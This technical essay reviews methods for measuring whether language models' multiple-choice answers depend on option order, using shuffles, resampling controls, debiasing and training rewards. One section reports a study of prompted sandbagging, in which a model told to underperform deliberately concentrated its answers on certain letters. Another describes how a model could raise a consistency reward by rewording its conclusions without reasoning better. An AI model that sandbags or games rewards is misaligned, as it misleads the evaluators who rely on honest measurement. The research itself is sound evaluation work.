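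If the conclusion is removed from the trace, the model may solve the question again. To test this, Chen and colleagues removed the whole trace. DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46.3% of the AIME problems when it could write freely, but none when it had to continue directly from "Thus, the answer is". Forcing an immediate answer is therefore the cleaner test, but it isn't enough for multiple-choice questions. On four-option science questions, the same model got 47.0% right with no trace and an immediate answer, compared with 78.8% with its trace. A fixed-trace experiment needs this no-trace baseline to avoid attributing answers to the trace that the model could have given without it.

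Another way to stop a model from solving the problem again is to hide the question and leave only the trace and the options. GPT-OSS-120B scored 63.7% on AIME with both the question and the stated answer hidden, so its intermediate steps contained much of the information needed to answer.

Wrong traces are more informative than correct ones here. If a trace correctly leads to 7.2%, a model that follows it and a model that solves the problem afresh both choose 7.2%. If the trace contains a misreading of the Huhulian question that leads to 24%, the first model chooses 24% and the second chooses 7.2%.

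Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, ran this kind of test without shuffling. They took flawed student solutions to mathematics problems, masked the final answers, and told models to continue the student's logic without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer 21.6% of the time and the correct answer 70.4% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned for the task reached the student's answer 70.2% of the time. So when a strong model answers correctly from a masked trace, that is weak evidence that it followed the trace, even if it was told to.

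The last control is to have the model write out the content of its chosen option, such as "7.2%", so the experimenter doesn't have to work out which option a letter refers to. This works best if the experimenter also replaces the letters in the trace. Otherwise, the model could read "C" in its trace, look up C in the new list, and write "4.67%".

Naming the content won't remove every mismatch. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) had simulated users challenge a model's correct answers over eight rounds. A judge that saw only the model's trace reported which answer the trace reached. When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer on four-option questions, its trace still reached the correct one 50.7% of the time. The figure was 55.1% when the options were removed and the model had to write a short answer. These mismatches arose under pressure from a user,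 but option letters can't explain all of them.

A judge can also help when options are shuffled, provided it compares the options' contents rather than their letters. The judge in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) extracts the trace's conclusion, translates the final letter into the content of that option, and compares the two. It abstains if there is no valid answer. For a fixed-trace test, it would have to use the old option order to translate letters in the trace and the new order to translate the second answer.

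### Training a model on the test

Huang and colleagues turned the test into a reward because ordinary reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess after faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound solution. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) also set out to fix this problem in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*.

ACRE, short for Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning, builds on GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization. GRPO samples several responses to each question, scores them, and makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely. ACRE adds a bonus that depends on both the original answer and the answer after the shuffle. The last column below uses an assumed base reward of 1 for a correct first answer and 0 for a wrong one, and omits the rewards for format and length.

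| First answer | Answer after the shuffle | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong content | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong content | 0 | 0 |

A correct answer that changes after the shuffle loses only 0.1, while a correct response of the preferred length earns an extra 0.2. The consistency penalty can still matter, mainly on questions the model already answers correctly, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. If every first answer in a group is right and half of them change after the shuffle, the rewards of 2 and 1.9 become +1 and −1. In a mixed group with rewards of 2, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the two correct responses get +1.06 and +0.94, so the model learns almost equally from both.

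The 0.9 for a wrong answer that becomes right changes the incentives much more. Under plain GRPO, such a response earns nothing for correctness. ACRE gives it most of the bonus, which makes sense if the trace was sound and the model just picked the wrong letter the first time, but also rewards a lucky second guess.

ACRE raised average accuracy over GRPO by 2.2 points on the three video benchmarks, from 61.5% to 63.7%, and by 1.5 points on two mathematics benchmarks, from 58.3% to 59.8%. In a separate run where both methods trained only on video questions, ACRE still led on the mathematics benchmarks, by 1.5 and 1.2 points. That run took 5.6 GPU-hours with ACRE and 4.5 with GRPO. The extra time is modest because the second pass generates only the final answer.

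Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose 4.8 points, compared with 1.5 on TempCompass and 0.3 on VideoMME. Huang and colleagues also compared bonus weights on MMVU, and the reported model uses the weights that scored best there. Some of the 4.8 points may therefore come from choosing the weights on the test set.

That comparison also casts doubt on whether consistency produced the gain. With the 0.9 raised to 1, a correct answer isn't penalized for changing after the shuffle, yet the model scored 64.5% on MMVU, compared with 60.8% for GRPO and 65.6% for the chosen weights. So 3.7 points of the 4.8-point gain appeared without that penalty. The extra credit for second answers may have produced much of the gain, although scores from single training runs could easily differ by a point or so by chance.

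The easiest way for a model to raise its OSCR is to end its traces with "the answer is 7.2%" instead of "the answer is C", which requires no improvement in the reasoning before that line. On MMVU, ACRE's OSCR was 24.8 points above GRPO's, while the judge's rate was only 3.1 points higher. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had mostly learned to state its conclusions in a form that doesn't depend on the order of the options. It would also fit a model that had learned to read the options more carefully on the second pass.

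Huang and colleagues present an attention map for one video question as evidence that ACRE attends to the content of the options. ACRE's attention was spread more over the options and the reasoning trace than GRPO's, which roughly indicates that it used those parts of the input more. But a model that only matched the conclusion stated in the trace to the list of options would also have to attend to the options.

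Rewards that don't use shuffling have related weaknesses. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) gives a trace a bonus when a slowly updated reference model assigns the correct answer a higher probability after that trace than after other traces in the group. A trace could raise that probability just by stating the correct letter. *CORA* (2026) trained a small model to judge whether traces support their answers and used its judgments as a reward. Replacing that model with GPT-4o-mini produced fewer inconsistent responses but lowered accuracy by 2.92 points, so closer agreement between traces and answers doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

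ACRE could be checked directly by rerunning the test on the GRPO model after replacing the option letters in its traces with the options' contents. If the GRPO model's OSCR on MMVU rose from 49.8% to near 75%, ACRE's advantage on that test would come mostly from how its traces word their conclusions. If it stayed near 50%, ACRE would have changed something else. Masking the conclusions in both models' traces would then help show whether the earlier steps lead more reliably to the chosen content with ACRE.

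## Did option order change the answer, or would it have changed anyway?

Many models sample their answers at random from a set of probabilities, so their answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model picks the same option content on 80% of questions when an experimenter asks each one in two different orders. If two answers to the same question in the same order match 88% of the time, 12 of the 20 points of disagreement would have occurred anyway, and order accounts for the other 8.

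### Asking twice in the same order

Ok and colleagues ran this check, the resampling control, on three closed OpenAI models, using questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. They asked each question in all four cyclic shifts of its answer options, then asked it again in the original order.

| Model | Changed somewhere across four orders | Changed between two orders | Changed on a repeat |
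|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 21.0% | 16.8% |

The first column can't be compared with the last, because four answers are more likely to include a difference than two. When we compare pairs with pairs, only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the options moved, by 4.2 points. On its own, the 34.2% figure makes the effect of order look much larger than it is.

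The control can also confirm that order matters. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for each option. Repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner 1.4% of the time, while swapping the two options changed it in 8.8% of pairs in one experiment and 8.5% in another, so random variation explains few of the changes seen after swapping.

The 8 points in the opening example are easy to misread as 8% of questions. Two quite different models would produce the same figures:

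- The first model's answer depends entirely on order for 8% of questions. On the rest, order has no effect, and two answers match 87% of the time.
- The second model gives one fixed answer to half of the questions. On the other half, it always gives one answer in the first order, but in the second order it gives that answer 60% of the time and a rival 40% of the time.

Each model's answers match 80% of the time when the option order changes and 88% of the time when the same order is repeated, averaged over the two orders. Yet order affects 8% of questions for the first model and 50% for the second.

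The second model also shows why the experimenter should repeat both orders. Its answers in the first order never vary, so repeating only that order would give 100% agreement and make all 20 points look like an effect of order. Ok and colleagues repeated only the original order, so their comparison could overstate or understate the effect of order.

The general formula is short. Let r_i be the probability that the model picks option i in one order, and s_i the probability in the other. Two answers match with probability Σr_i² if both come from the first order, Σs_i² if both come from the second, and Σr_i s_i if one comes from each. The average of the first two minus the third is:

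extra disagreement = ½ × Σ(r_i − s_i)²

Because the differences are squared, small shifts have little effect. If reordering moves 10 percentage points of probability from one option to another, it raises disagreement by only one percentage point.

When a model reports probabilities, an experimenter can measure the shift directly but has to correct for noise. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested whether adding a third option changed Jev's preference between two others. It ran each set of options twice, squared the shift between the sets, and subtracted the squared difference between repeat runs, averaged over the two sets. On simulated data with no real shift, this averaged zero, whereas subtracting the size of the noise from the size of the shift gave a result that was too high. The same correction would work for comparing two orders of the same options.

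### When the same prompt always gives the same answer

An experimenter can turn off sampling by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take its most probable next token. Ok and colleagues did this for their main experiments on open models, and assumed that a repeat would give the same answer. The resampling control then has nothing to subtract. (Hosted models may still vary a little at temperature zero.)

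But a small edit to the prompt can still change the answer when two options have nearly equal probabilities. If 7.2% and 24% are nearly tied, changing "What percentage" to "What share" might be enough. Reordering the options is also an edit to the prompt, so almost any other edit may have caused some of the same changes.

At temperature zero, rewording the prompt is a fairer control than rerunning it. The experimenter keeps the options in the same order, rewords the question or instructions without changing their meaning, and counts how many answers change. If shuffling changes 12% of answers and rewording changes 9%, only 3 percentage points are specific to order.

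*SCORE* (2025) tests each kind of change separately: ten versions of the prompt, five random seeds at temperature 0.7, and different option orders. This is a good template, as long as the experimenter compares pairs of answers throughout.

It is hard to choose a rewording that disturbs the prompt about as much as a shuffle does, because a shuffle moves every option and a new instruction may leave them all untouched. Trying several rewordings at least shows how much the result depends on which one is used. An answer that changes under both edits still depends on order, since the control only tests whether reordering has an effect that other edits don't.

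Which questions are close calls for a model can be fairly arbitrary. Khan and colleagues measured how often reordering the options changed the answer to each question, before and after they rounded the model's weights to 4 bits. The two measurements correlated at 0.64 for the larger Qwen3 model and only 0.20 for the smaller one, which the rounding had badly damaged. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence about the question or about any lasting property of the model.

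### A bonus for the right place

A latent-score model defines a close call precisely. Each option has a hidden score for its content, its position in the list may add a bonus, and the option with the highest total becomes the answer.

Suppose the option listed first gets a bonus of 1. On the Huhulian question, a weak model might give 7.2%, the correct answer, a content score of 2 and 24% a score of 1.5. The model is then right when 7.2% is listed first (3 to 1.5) and wrong when 24% is first (2 to 2.5). For 2 + 2, the same model might give "4" a content score of 5.5 and "5" a score of 1.5. Listing "5" first raises its total to only 2.5, so the model is right in both orders. The bonus changes the answer only where it exceeds the gap in content scores.

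Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, added random variation to the scores. They had asked ten models to pick out their own answers from a list, and used this model to explain the position bias they found. If each score varies normally with a variance of 1, option A in the favoured place beats option B with probability

Φ((μ_A − μ_B + β) / √2)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average content scores, β is the bonus, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applying this to the two questions above, with gaps of 0.5 and 4 and a bonus of 1, gives:

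| | Narrow gap (0.5) | Wide gap (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the correct option has the bonus | 85.6% | 99.98% |
| Right when the wrong option has the bonus | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| Answer differs between the two orders | 59.8% | 1.7% |
| Answer differs on a repeat (average of both orders) | 35.4% | 1.7% |

Option order adds 24.4 points of disagreement on the narrow question and about 0.03 points on the wide one, which is too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. Without the bonus, the answer to the narrow question would still differ between the two orders 46.2% of the time.

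So the share of changed answers reflects both position bias and uncertainty. An uncertain model can change its answers often with little or no position bias, and easy questions can hide a strong bias.

The latent-score model also explains why Davidson and colleagues found that models tended to be more accurate when they chose against their usual position bias. Claude 3 Opus usually favored the last option but was more often right when it picked the first. On the narrow question above, choices of the unfavored position are right 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the favored position, because an option without the bonus usually needs better content to win.

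A fixed bonus for position is a simplification, though. In the same experiments, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no position bias with two options but strongly favored the last ones with three or five, and longer answers increased the bias of several models.

One way to observe the position bonus directly is to make all the options identical. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) studied Laya, a small model that scores all the options at once instead of writing an answer. Laya's developers had noted in their code that five identical options received scores spread over 3.59 points. Since the options had the same text, the spread must have come from their positions.

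Evidence from real questions also fits the idea that narrow gaps produce changed answers. When Khan and L reordered the options of 951 questions, Laya's answer changed on 54% of the third where it was least confident, 16% of the middle third and 8% of the most confident third. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of each model's top two options in the original order. When they paired a question whose answer changed with order and one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 76% among questions the model got wrong in every order, so the gap doesn't only reflect accuracy.

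Khan and L's training experiment supports the same conclusion. The original Laya changed its answer on 25.8% of the questions and was right 69.1% of the time. Fine-tuning it on 2,818 similar examples, without shuffling their options, raised accuracy to 86.6% and cut answer changes to 11.4%. Shuffling the options during training cut them further, to 7.2%. Most of the drop in answer changes therefore came without shuffling, probably because the model had become more certain of its answers. The training may also have weakened its preference for certain positions, since the correct answers were spread evenly across them.

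### How often answers change, and where they go

If changed answers mix two things, it would help to measure them separately. Ok and colleagues do this with the product rule mentioned earlier, which holds when every option appears in every place equally often:

SD(f) = F × SD(g)

F is their flip rate, which counts any change of answer across the full set of orders. f is the share of all answers that falls on each letter, and g is the same share for only the questions that flip. SD is the standard deviation across letters, and SD(g) is the positional skew.

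The rule works because answers that follow the content spread evenly over the letters, so only questions whose answers flip can make the overall distribution uneven.

Ok and colleagues measured the flip rate and the skew for 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks, though not every model on every benchmark. The flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). The skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33) but closely matched each model's letter preferences, estimated on separate questions. Dividing those preferences out of the model's probabilities reduced the skew but barely affected the flip rate.

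Part of the correlation between flip rate and accuracy is arithmetic. Every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer, so with k options and an average accuracy of A, the flip rate can't exceed k × (1 − A). On four-option questions, a model that is right 95% of the time can flip on at most 20% of them. But this limit has no effect on four-option tests when accuracy is 75% or lower, and the correlation in that range was still −0.88.

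In the latent-score model, the flip rate mostly tracks how narrow the content gaps are, and the skew mostly tracks which letters get the bonus. This interpretation rests on correlations, and Ok and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty causes the flips.

In practice, a model's flip rate and its preference for a position can vary separately. Jev's flip rates in the two experiments above were almost identical, but it leaned toward the second option in one and had almost no lean in the other. Khan and colleagues compared their damaged 4-bit model with a hypothetical model of the same accuracy whose errors were random and evenly spread. The real model flipped 5.1 points less often, but its letter distribution was much more uneven, scoring 0.53 on their earlier scale compared with 0.06 for the hypothetical model. The real model's lost accuracy was enough to explain its flips but not its preference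 for A.

*Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023) found that choosing the worst option order for each question lowered accuracy much more than moving every correct answer to any one letter, and concluded that position bias couldn't explain the drop. Uncertainty probably explains much of it, because a search for the worst order finds every question on which the model is nearly undecided, whichever letter it favors.

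Separating the factors also matters when judging remedies. Ok and colleagues compared dividing out the letter preference with combining each order's probabilities with those from the reversed order. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst letters for the correct answer fell from 16.7 points to 9.6 with the first method and 8.2 with the second. The first method left the flip rate unchanged, while the second removed about a third of the flips. For some of the questions that stopped flipping, the model settled on a wrong option. With the second method, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

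### Can a model be too accurate to test?

Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, claims that position bias is detectable only when a model's accuracy is between roughly 60% and 95%. He gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, questions from five MMLU subjects with the answer options in every order, at temperature zero. He then tested whether each model chose some letters more often than others. The strongest models score above this accuracy range on MMLU, so he argues that a finding of no bias there should be read as "not measurable, not unbiased".

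The upper limit makes sense because a model that gets nearly everything right has wide content gaps, so a bonus rarely changes its answer. But 95% isn't a fixed boundary, because it depends on how many questions the experimenter asks. Tamba made 24,000 calls. With 24 orders per question, an even split over four models and five subjects would be 50 questions for each combination. A model with 97% accuracy would then give only about 36 wrong answers out of 1,200 in each subject, which isn't many for detecting a preference. A larger or harder set of questions could reveal a bias that this one missed. So could the model's probabilities, which may shift with order even when the answer stays the same.

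The lower limit is more doubtful as a general rule. Tamba attributes it to the difficulty of processing the questions, which outweighs differences between subjects. But when Khan and colleagues rounded their smaller model's weights to 3 bits, it scored 25.4%, about chance, and its letter preference was stronger than at 4 bits. The latent-score model predicts this because even a small bonus can decide the answer when content scores are nearly equal. A low score may make it hard to tell why a model favors a letter, but researchers can still detect the preference.

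### Different answers, same distribution

A bias can be obvious over a whole test but hard to see on individual questions. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) studied models instructed to answer badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Sandbagging worries safety researchers because it could hide a model's dangerous abilities. An earlier pilot had suggested that Llama-3-8B followed this instruction by favoring certain answer letters.

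Cacioli gave the model 2,000 ten-option questions, with and without the instruction, in the original order and after a random cyclic shift that moved every option. If the instructed model were choosing by position, it should have chosen the same letter after the shift. Before collecting the data, he set a threshold of the same letter on more than 50% of questions, along with two other conditions.

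The instructed model kept the same letter on 37.3% of questions, kept the same content on 19.7%, and changed both on 43.0%. This outcome was ambiguous under the rule set in advance.

The distribution of letters barely changed when the options were shifted. When instructed to do badly, the model chose E for 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after the shift. F went from 17.2% to 17.5%, and G from 12.1% to 12.8%. Cacioli reports a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, of 0.027 between the two orders and 0.386 between the honest and instructed conditions. These are probably square roots of divergences, since a true divergence in bits couldn't exceed the total variation distance, which was 0.025 between the two orders. The total variation distance is also easier to interpret, because it is the share of answers that would have to move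 to other letters for the two distributions to match. That share was 2.5% for the shift and 48.1% for the instruction.

The distribution suggests position bias because it was so lopsided and stayed lopsided in the same places after all the contents had moved. Stability alone would not be enough, since a model that follows content can also have a stable distribution if the correct answers are spread evenly before and after the shift.

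The two results are compatible. If the model had drawn a letter at random for each question, using the proportions above, it would have kept the same letter about 31% of the time, and the observed 37.3% is not far above that. Cacioli's explanation is that the model's top choice depends on the whole prompt, so moving the options' contents changes which questions get E without changing how many do. Even the answers that changed both letter and content stayed mostly within E, F and G, whereas under the simple p, b, g model from earlier, many of them would be evenly spread guesses.

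Content still had some influence. The model kept the same content 19.7% of the time, compared with about 8% expected from random draws. When the correct answer was at E, the model chose it 72.1% of the time, compared with 49.9% for E overall. This looks like a large bonus for position E added to scores that still depended on content.

In option shuffling, a threshold for the same-letter rate needs a realistic baseline. With ten options, a model that guesses uniformly will repeat its letter 10% of the time, but one that strongly favors a few letters can reach about 31% with no consistency on individual questions. Cacioli recommends that future tests rely mainly on the distribution of chosen letters and treat the question-by-question comparison as secondary. But that distribution can't show whether order changed a particular answer.

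Sampling made the individual answers even less informative. In a follow-up at temperature 0.7, Cacioli asked each question five times in each order and compared the most common answers. The most common letter made up only 47.4% of the five answers on average, and it stayed the same across orders on 18.1% of questions. E and F were still chosen most often overall.

These results come from one small model, with weights compressed to about 5 bits, and one very explicit instruction. Cacioli also tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, but the instruction lowered their accuracy by only 1.3 and 2.5 points and didn't concentrate their answers on a few letters. A more capable model might sandbag by identifying the right answer and choosing a plausible wrong one, which would leave no such pattern in the letters.

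## What moves the answer: the letter, the place or the surrounding options?

Moving an option to a new place in the list also changes its letter and the options around it. If the option "7.2%" moves from C to D and the model stops choosing it, the cause could be the letter D, the fourth position, or that "15.6%" no longer comes after it.

An experimenter can separate the letter from the other two by letting the letters run out of order. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) compares three changes: moving only the letters, moving each option together with its letter, and moving the contents as in an ordinary shuffle. Here they are for the Huhulian question, each with a shift of one place:

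| Place | Original | Only letters move | Letter and content move together | Ordinary shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A. 24% | B. 24% | D. 15.6% | A. 15.6% |
| Second | B. 4.67% | C. 4.67% | A. 24% | B. 24% |
| Third | C. 7.2% | D. 7.2% | B. 4.67% | C. 4.67% |
| Fourth | D. 15.6% | A. 15.6% | C. 7.2% | D. 7.2% |

The imaginary model that always answered B could be following the letter B or the second position. An ordinary shuffle doesn't distinguish the two, because the model picks "24%" either way. When only the letters move, it picks "24%" if it follows the letter and stays with "4.67%" if it follows the position. When each letter moves with its content, it stays with "4.67%" if it follows the letter and picks "24%" if it follows the position.

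Neither change separates an option's place from its surroundings, which takes a different experiment.

### Changing or removing the letters

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried two ways of isolating the letter's effect. First they scrambled the letters, so that B might label the first option in one question and the third in another. This spreads any preference for second place over all four letters but leaves a preference for B intact. Then they removed the letters, which leaves only a preference for place.

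They measured imbalance by taking the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is at A, then at B, and so on, and calculating the standard deviation of those figures. Many papers call this RStd. A model that treats all positions alike should score close to zero. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions:

| Letters | RStd, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | RStd, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
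|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the usual order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Scrambled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

The imbalance remained after scrambling and mostly disappeared when the letters were removed, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that a preference for letters was the main cause. They also criticized Pezeshkpour and Hruschka for blaming position without varying the letters.

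Removing the letters also changes how the models answer, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out its chosen option in full, and for open models the researchers compared how probable each option's text was, adjusted for length. Some of the drop in imbalance may come from this change. Scrambling avoids that problem but produces an odd-looking prompt, which probably explains the loss of three or four points of accuracy.

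The result also varied between models. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still strongly preferred certain places without the letters. For two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the imbalance on MMLU and ARC, so their preferences for letters and places may have partly cancelled each other out. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites another of Zheng and colleagues' results, in which Falcon-7B-Instruct's RStd fell from 28.7 to 13.7, which still leaves a large imbalance.

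These models are all several generations old, and later results are less clear-cut. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols that have no natural order. Models still favored some symbols over others, and shuffling the symbols or the option texts changed the bias unpredictably. So a preference for certain letters can't just come from how common "A" is in English.

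*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found the opposite effect. When models wrote multiple-choice questions themselves, removing the letters made them put the correct answer first more often. Writing a question is a different task from answering one, but the result is a reason not to assume that letters always add bias. The 2023 finding that letters can have an effect of their own still holds. Whether they matter more than places seems to depend on the model and the task.

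A model's answers can also change often when it has almost no overall preference for any position. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,140 MMLU questions with the options in every cyclic shift. When they told it to reason before answering, its RStd fell from 5.56 to 0.81, but the share of questions on which its answer changed between shifts fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. Some of those changes may come from the model writing a different reasoning trace each time, but a general preference for one letter or place can't explain many of them.

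### Estimating a preference and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It treats the probability that a model gives a letter as the product of two things, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(letter) ∝ prior for the letter × belief in the content beside it

Suppose a model's beliefs about the Huhulian question are 0.4 for 7.2%, 0.3 for 24%, 0.2 for 15.6% and 0.1 for 4.67%, and that it favors the letters A to D in the ratio 4:3:2:1. An experimenter who ran all four cyclic shifts would see the middle columns of this table:

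| Letter | Original order | Shift by 1 | Shift by 2 | Shift by 3 | Estimated prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.1 |

The last column is the geometric mean of each row, rescaled so that the column adds up to 1. It recovers the 4:3:2:1 preference because each content appears once beside each letter and so contributes equally to every row.

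In the original order, the model chooses 24%, which is option A. Dividing the column for that order by the prior gives 1.2 for A, 0.4 for B, 1.6 for C and 0.8 for D, so the corrected answer is 7.2%, which is option C. The corrected answer is also 7.2% in the other three orders.

PriDe saves computing time by running the cyclic shifts on only a few questions, often 5% of the test. It averages the priors from those questions and uses the average to correct the rest, which need only one run each. It doesn't need an answer key.

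A successful correction doesn't show that the letters caused the bias, because the estimated prior also includes any preference for place, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The correction works perfectly in the example only because I built the example from PriDe's assumptions, including that the probability the model gives an option's content doesn't depend on where the other options are. If it does, no single set of four weights will correct every question.

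Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, found a case where this kind of correction did not help. They trained a small model to score options directly, without writing a letter, and applied PriDe to the options' places in the list. They measured the accuracy drop, which is average accuracy minus the share of questions the model got right in every order they tried. Over seven datasets, PriDe raised the drop from 10.4 points to 12.5.

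Most of that increase came from three datasets with few questions and many options. On one of them, PriDe had to estimate 151 weights from ten questions, which were 5% of the test. The larger datasets are more informative. The drop went from 9.1 to 9.3 points on MMLU and from 17.1 to 17.8 on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Liu and colleagues infer that order affected this model mainly in ways specific to each question. That fits Ok and colleagues' earlier finding that dividing out letter preferences left the flip rate almost unchanged. However, Liu and colleagues had spread the correct answers evenly over all places in the training data, so their model was less likely than most to learn a general preference.

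### Rearranging only the implausible options

A question-specific effect could come from the surrounding options. *Consider, Then Choose* tested this with controlled shuffles of the options in 600 classification questions, each with 20 options. The researchers first scored each option by showing it to the model alone and asking whether it was correct, so order couldn't affect the scores. They called the three highest-scoring options the candidates, and for most questions these held 99.9% of the total probability.

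They then gave the model the full list, took the letter with the highest probability as its answer, and compared three ways of rearranging the options:

| What moved | Qwen3-8B answers changed | Gemma 4 12B answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three candidates, among their own places | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Only the other 17 options | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| All 20 options | 17.8% | 11.0% |

The second shuffle changed about as many answers as the first, even though it moves only options that the model gives almost no chance. The differences between the first two rows are too small to show which shuffle had the larger effect.

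Suppose the candidates are at C, H and P in both shuffles, and only the other 17 options move. If the model switches from the candidate at C to the one at H, a bias toward the letter C or third place can't explain the switch, because it helps the same candidate by the same amount in both shuffles. The arrangement of the other 17 options must have made the difference.

This argument covers only switches between candidates, but the model sometimes chooses one of the other 17 options. If the shuffle moves one of those to a letter the model favors and the model then picks it, letter preference could still explain the switch. Under the full shuffle, the paper's percentages imply that both of Qwen3-8B's answers were candidates in only 67 of the 107 cases where its answer changed. The same count for the second shuffle would isolate the effect of the surrounding options better. Options also differ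 in length, so rearranging the others can move a candidate a few words up or down the prompt even though it keeps its place in the list.

The percentages also can't be read as shares of a total, because the two partial shuffles changed 14.0% and 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, which add up to much more than the 17.8% changed by the full shuffle. Probably the model was unsure about many of the same questions, so either partial shuffle could change its answer. When the model's one-at-a-time scores gave the top option less than 90% of the probability, the second shuffle changed 30.3% of answers, compared with 10.7% of the rest. Rewording the question might also have changed some of the answers the model was unsure about.

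### Runoff: comparing only the candidates

The same paper proposes a method called Runoff, which takes the implausible options out of the final comparison. It has two stages:

1. The model scores each option alone. Runoff keeps the highest-scoring options until they hold at least 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three, and ranks them by score.
2. The model compares these candidates in every cyclic shift of that ranking. For candidates a, b and c, the lists are abc, bca and cab. Runoff averages the log-probabilities over the lists and picks the best.

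Neither stage uses the original order of the question's options, so the model receives exactly the same requests after a shuffle. The answer can change only if the model responds differently to identical requests.

The researchers also tested parts of the method separately. These figures are averages over Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on five datasets, with between 3 and 20 options per question:

| Method | Accuracy | Changed by a shuffle |
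|---|---|---|
| All options in one list | 68.3% | 18.6% |
| All options, averaged over cyclic shifts | 70.3% | 9.3% |
| Each option scored alone | 63.3% | 0% |
| Candidates only, in their original order | 68.3% | 15.8% |
| Candidates only, averaged over cyclic shifts (Runoff) | 69.0% | 0% |

In the fourth row, removing the implausible options but leaving the candidates in their original order lowered the share of changed answers only from 18.6% to 15.8%. So the arrangement of implausible options can change answers, but the order of the candidates alone was enough to produce most of the sensitivity.

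The third row shows why Runoff needs its second stage. A model that sees one option at a time can't compare it with the alternatives. Hanna and Feng had this problem when they asked models to score each option separately from 0 to 100. Tied scores decided whether the answer counted as correct for 4.9% to 21.2% of MMLU questions, depending on the model. On questions with options like "all of the above", which make no sense alone, this method was 12 to 23 points less accurate than asking normally.

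Runoff has a milder version of the same weakness, because its first stage can discard the correct answer. On MMLU-Pro with Gemma 4 12B, it scored 57.0%, while averaging over the cyclic shifts of all the options scored 60.1%. When there are many options, Runoff processes less text. With 20 options and four candidates, the model reads 36 option texts instead of 400. Liu and colleagues tested Runoff on their own model and also found no changed answers and no loss of average accuracy, but Runoff used 14 to 32 times as many tokens as a single run.

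Runoff makes a system's answers independent of option order without removing the model's preferences. As long as repeated requests get the same answer, a system with Runoff will always pass a shuffle test, so we learn nothing new about the model when it passes.

### Models that never write a letter

Laya, the model in Khan and L's experiments, scores its options without writing a letter, but reordering them still changed its answer on about a quarter of questions. A tendency to write certain letters therefore can't be the only cause of order effects.

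Khan and L also ran their own test with identical options, assigning the letters to places at random. With 12 options, an even split would give each place 8.3% of the probability, but Laya's probabilities ranged from 4% to 18% depending on the place. Laya also favored some letters, though less strongly. So the letters in a prompt can influence a model even when it doesn't have to write one.

Laya's code includes an alternative layout that gives every option the same starting position and has the model encode each option without access to the others. Khan and L fine-tuned Laya with this layout and with the usual one, on the same shuffled examples. The answer changed on 0.5% of questions with the alternative layout and 7.2% with the usual one, while average accuracy was almost identical (86.0% and 86.3%). With the alternative layout, the preference for certain places nearly vanished in the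 identical-options test, but the preference for certain letters didn't.

Liu and colleagues used much the same idea, which they call tree attention. It eliminated order effects in their model, again without lowering average accuracy when they trained the model that way. Both designs remove information about an option's place and the surrounding options at the same time, so the results show that order effects depend on one or both of these, but not which.

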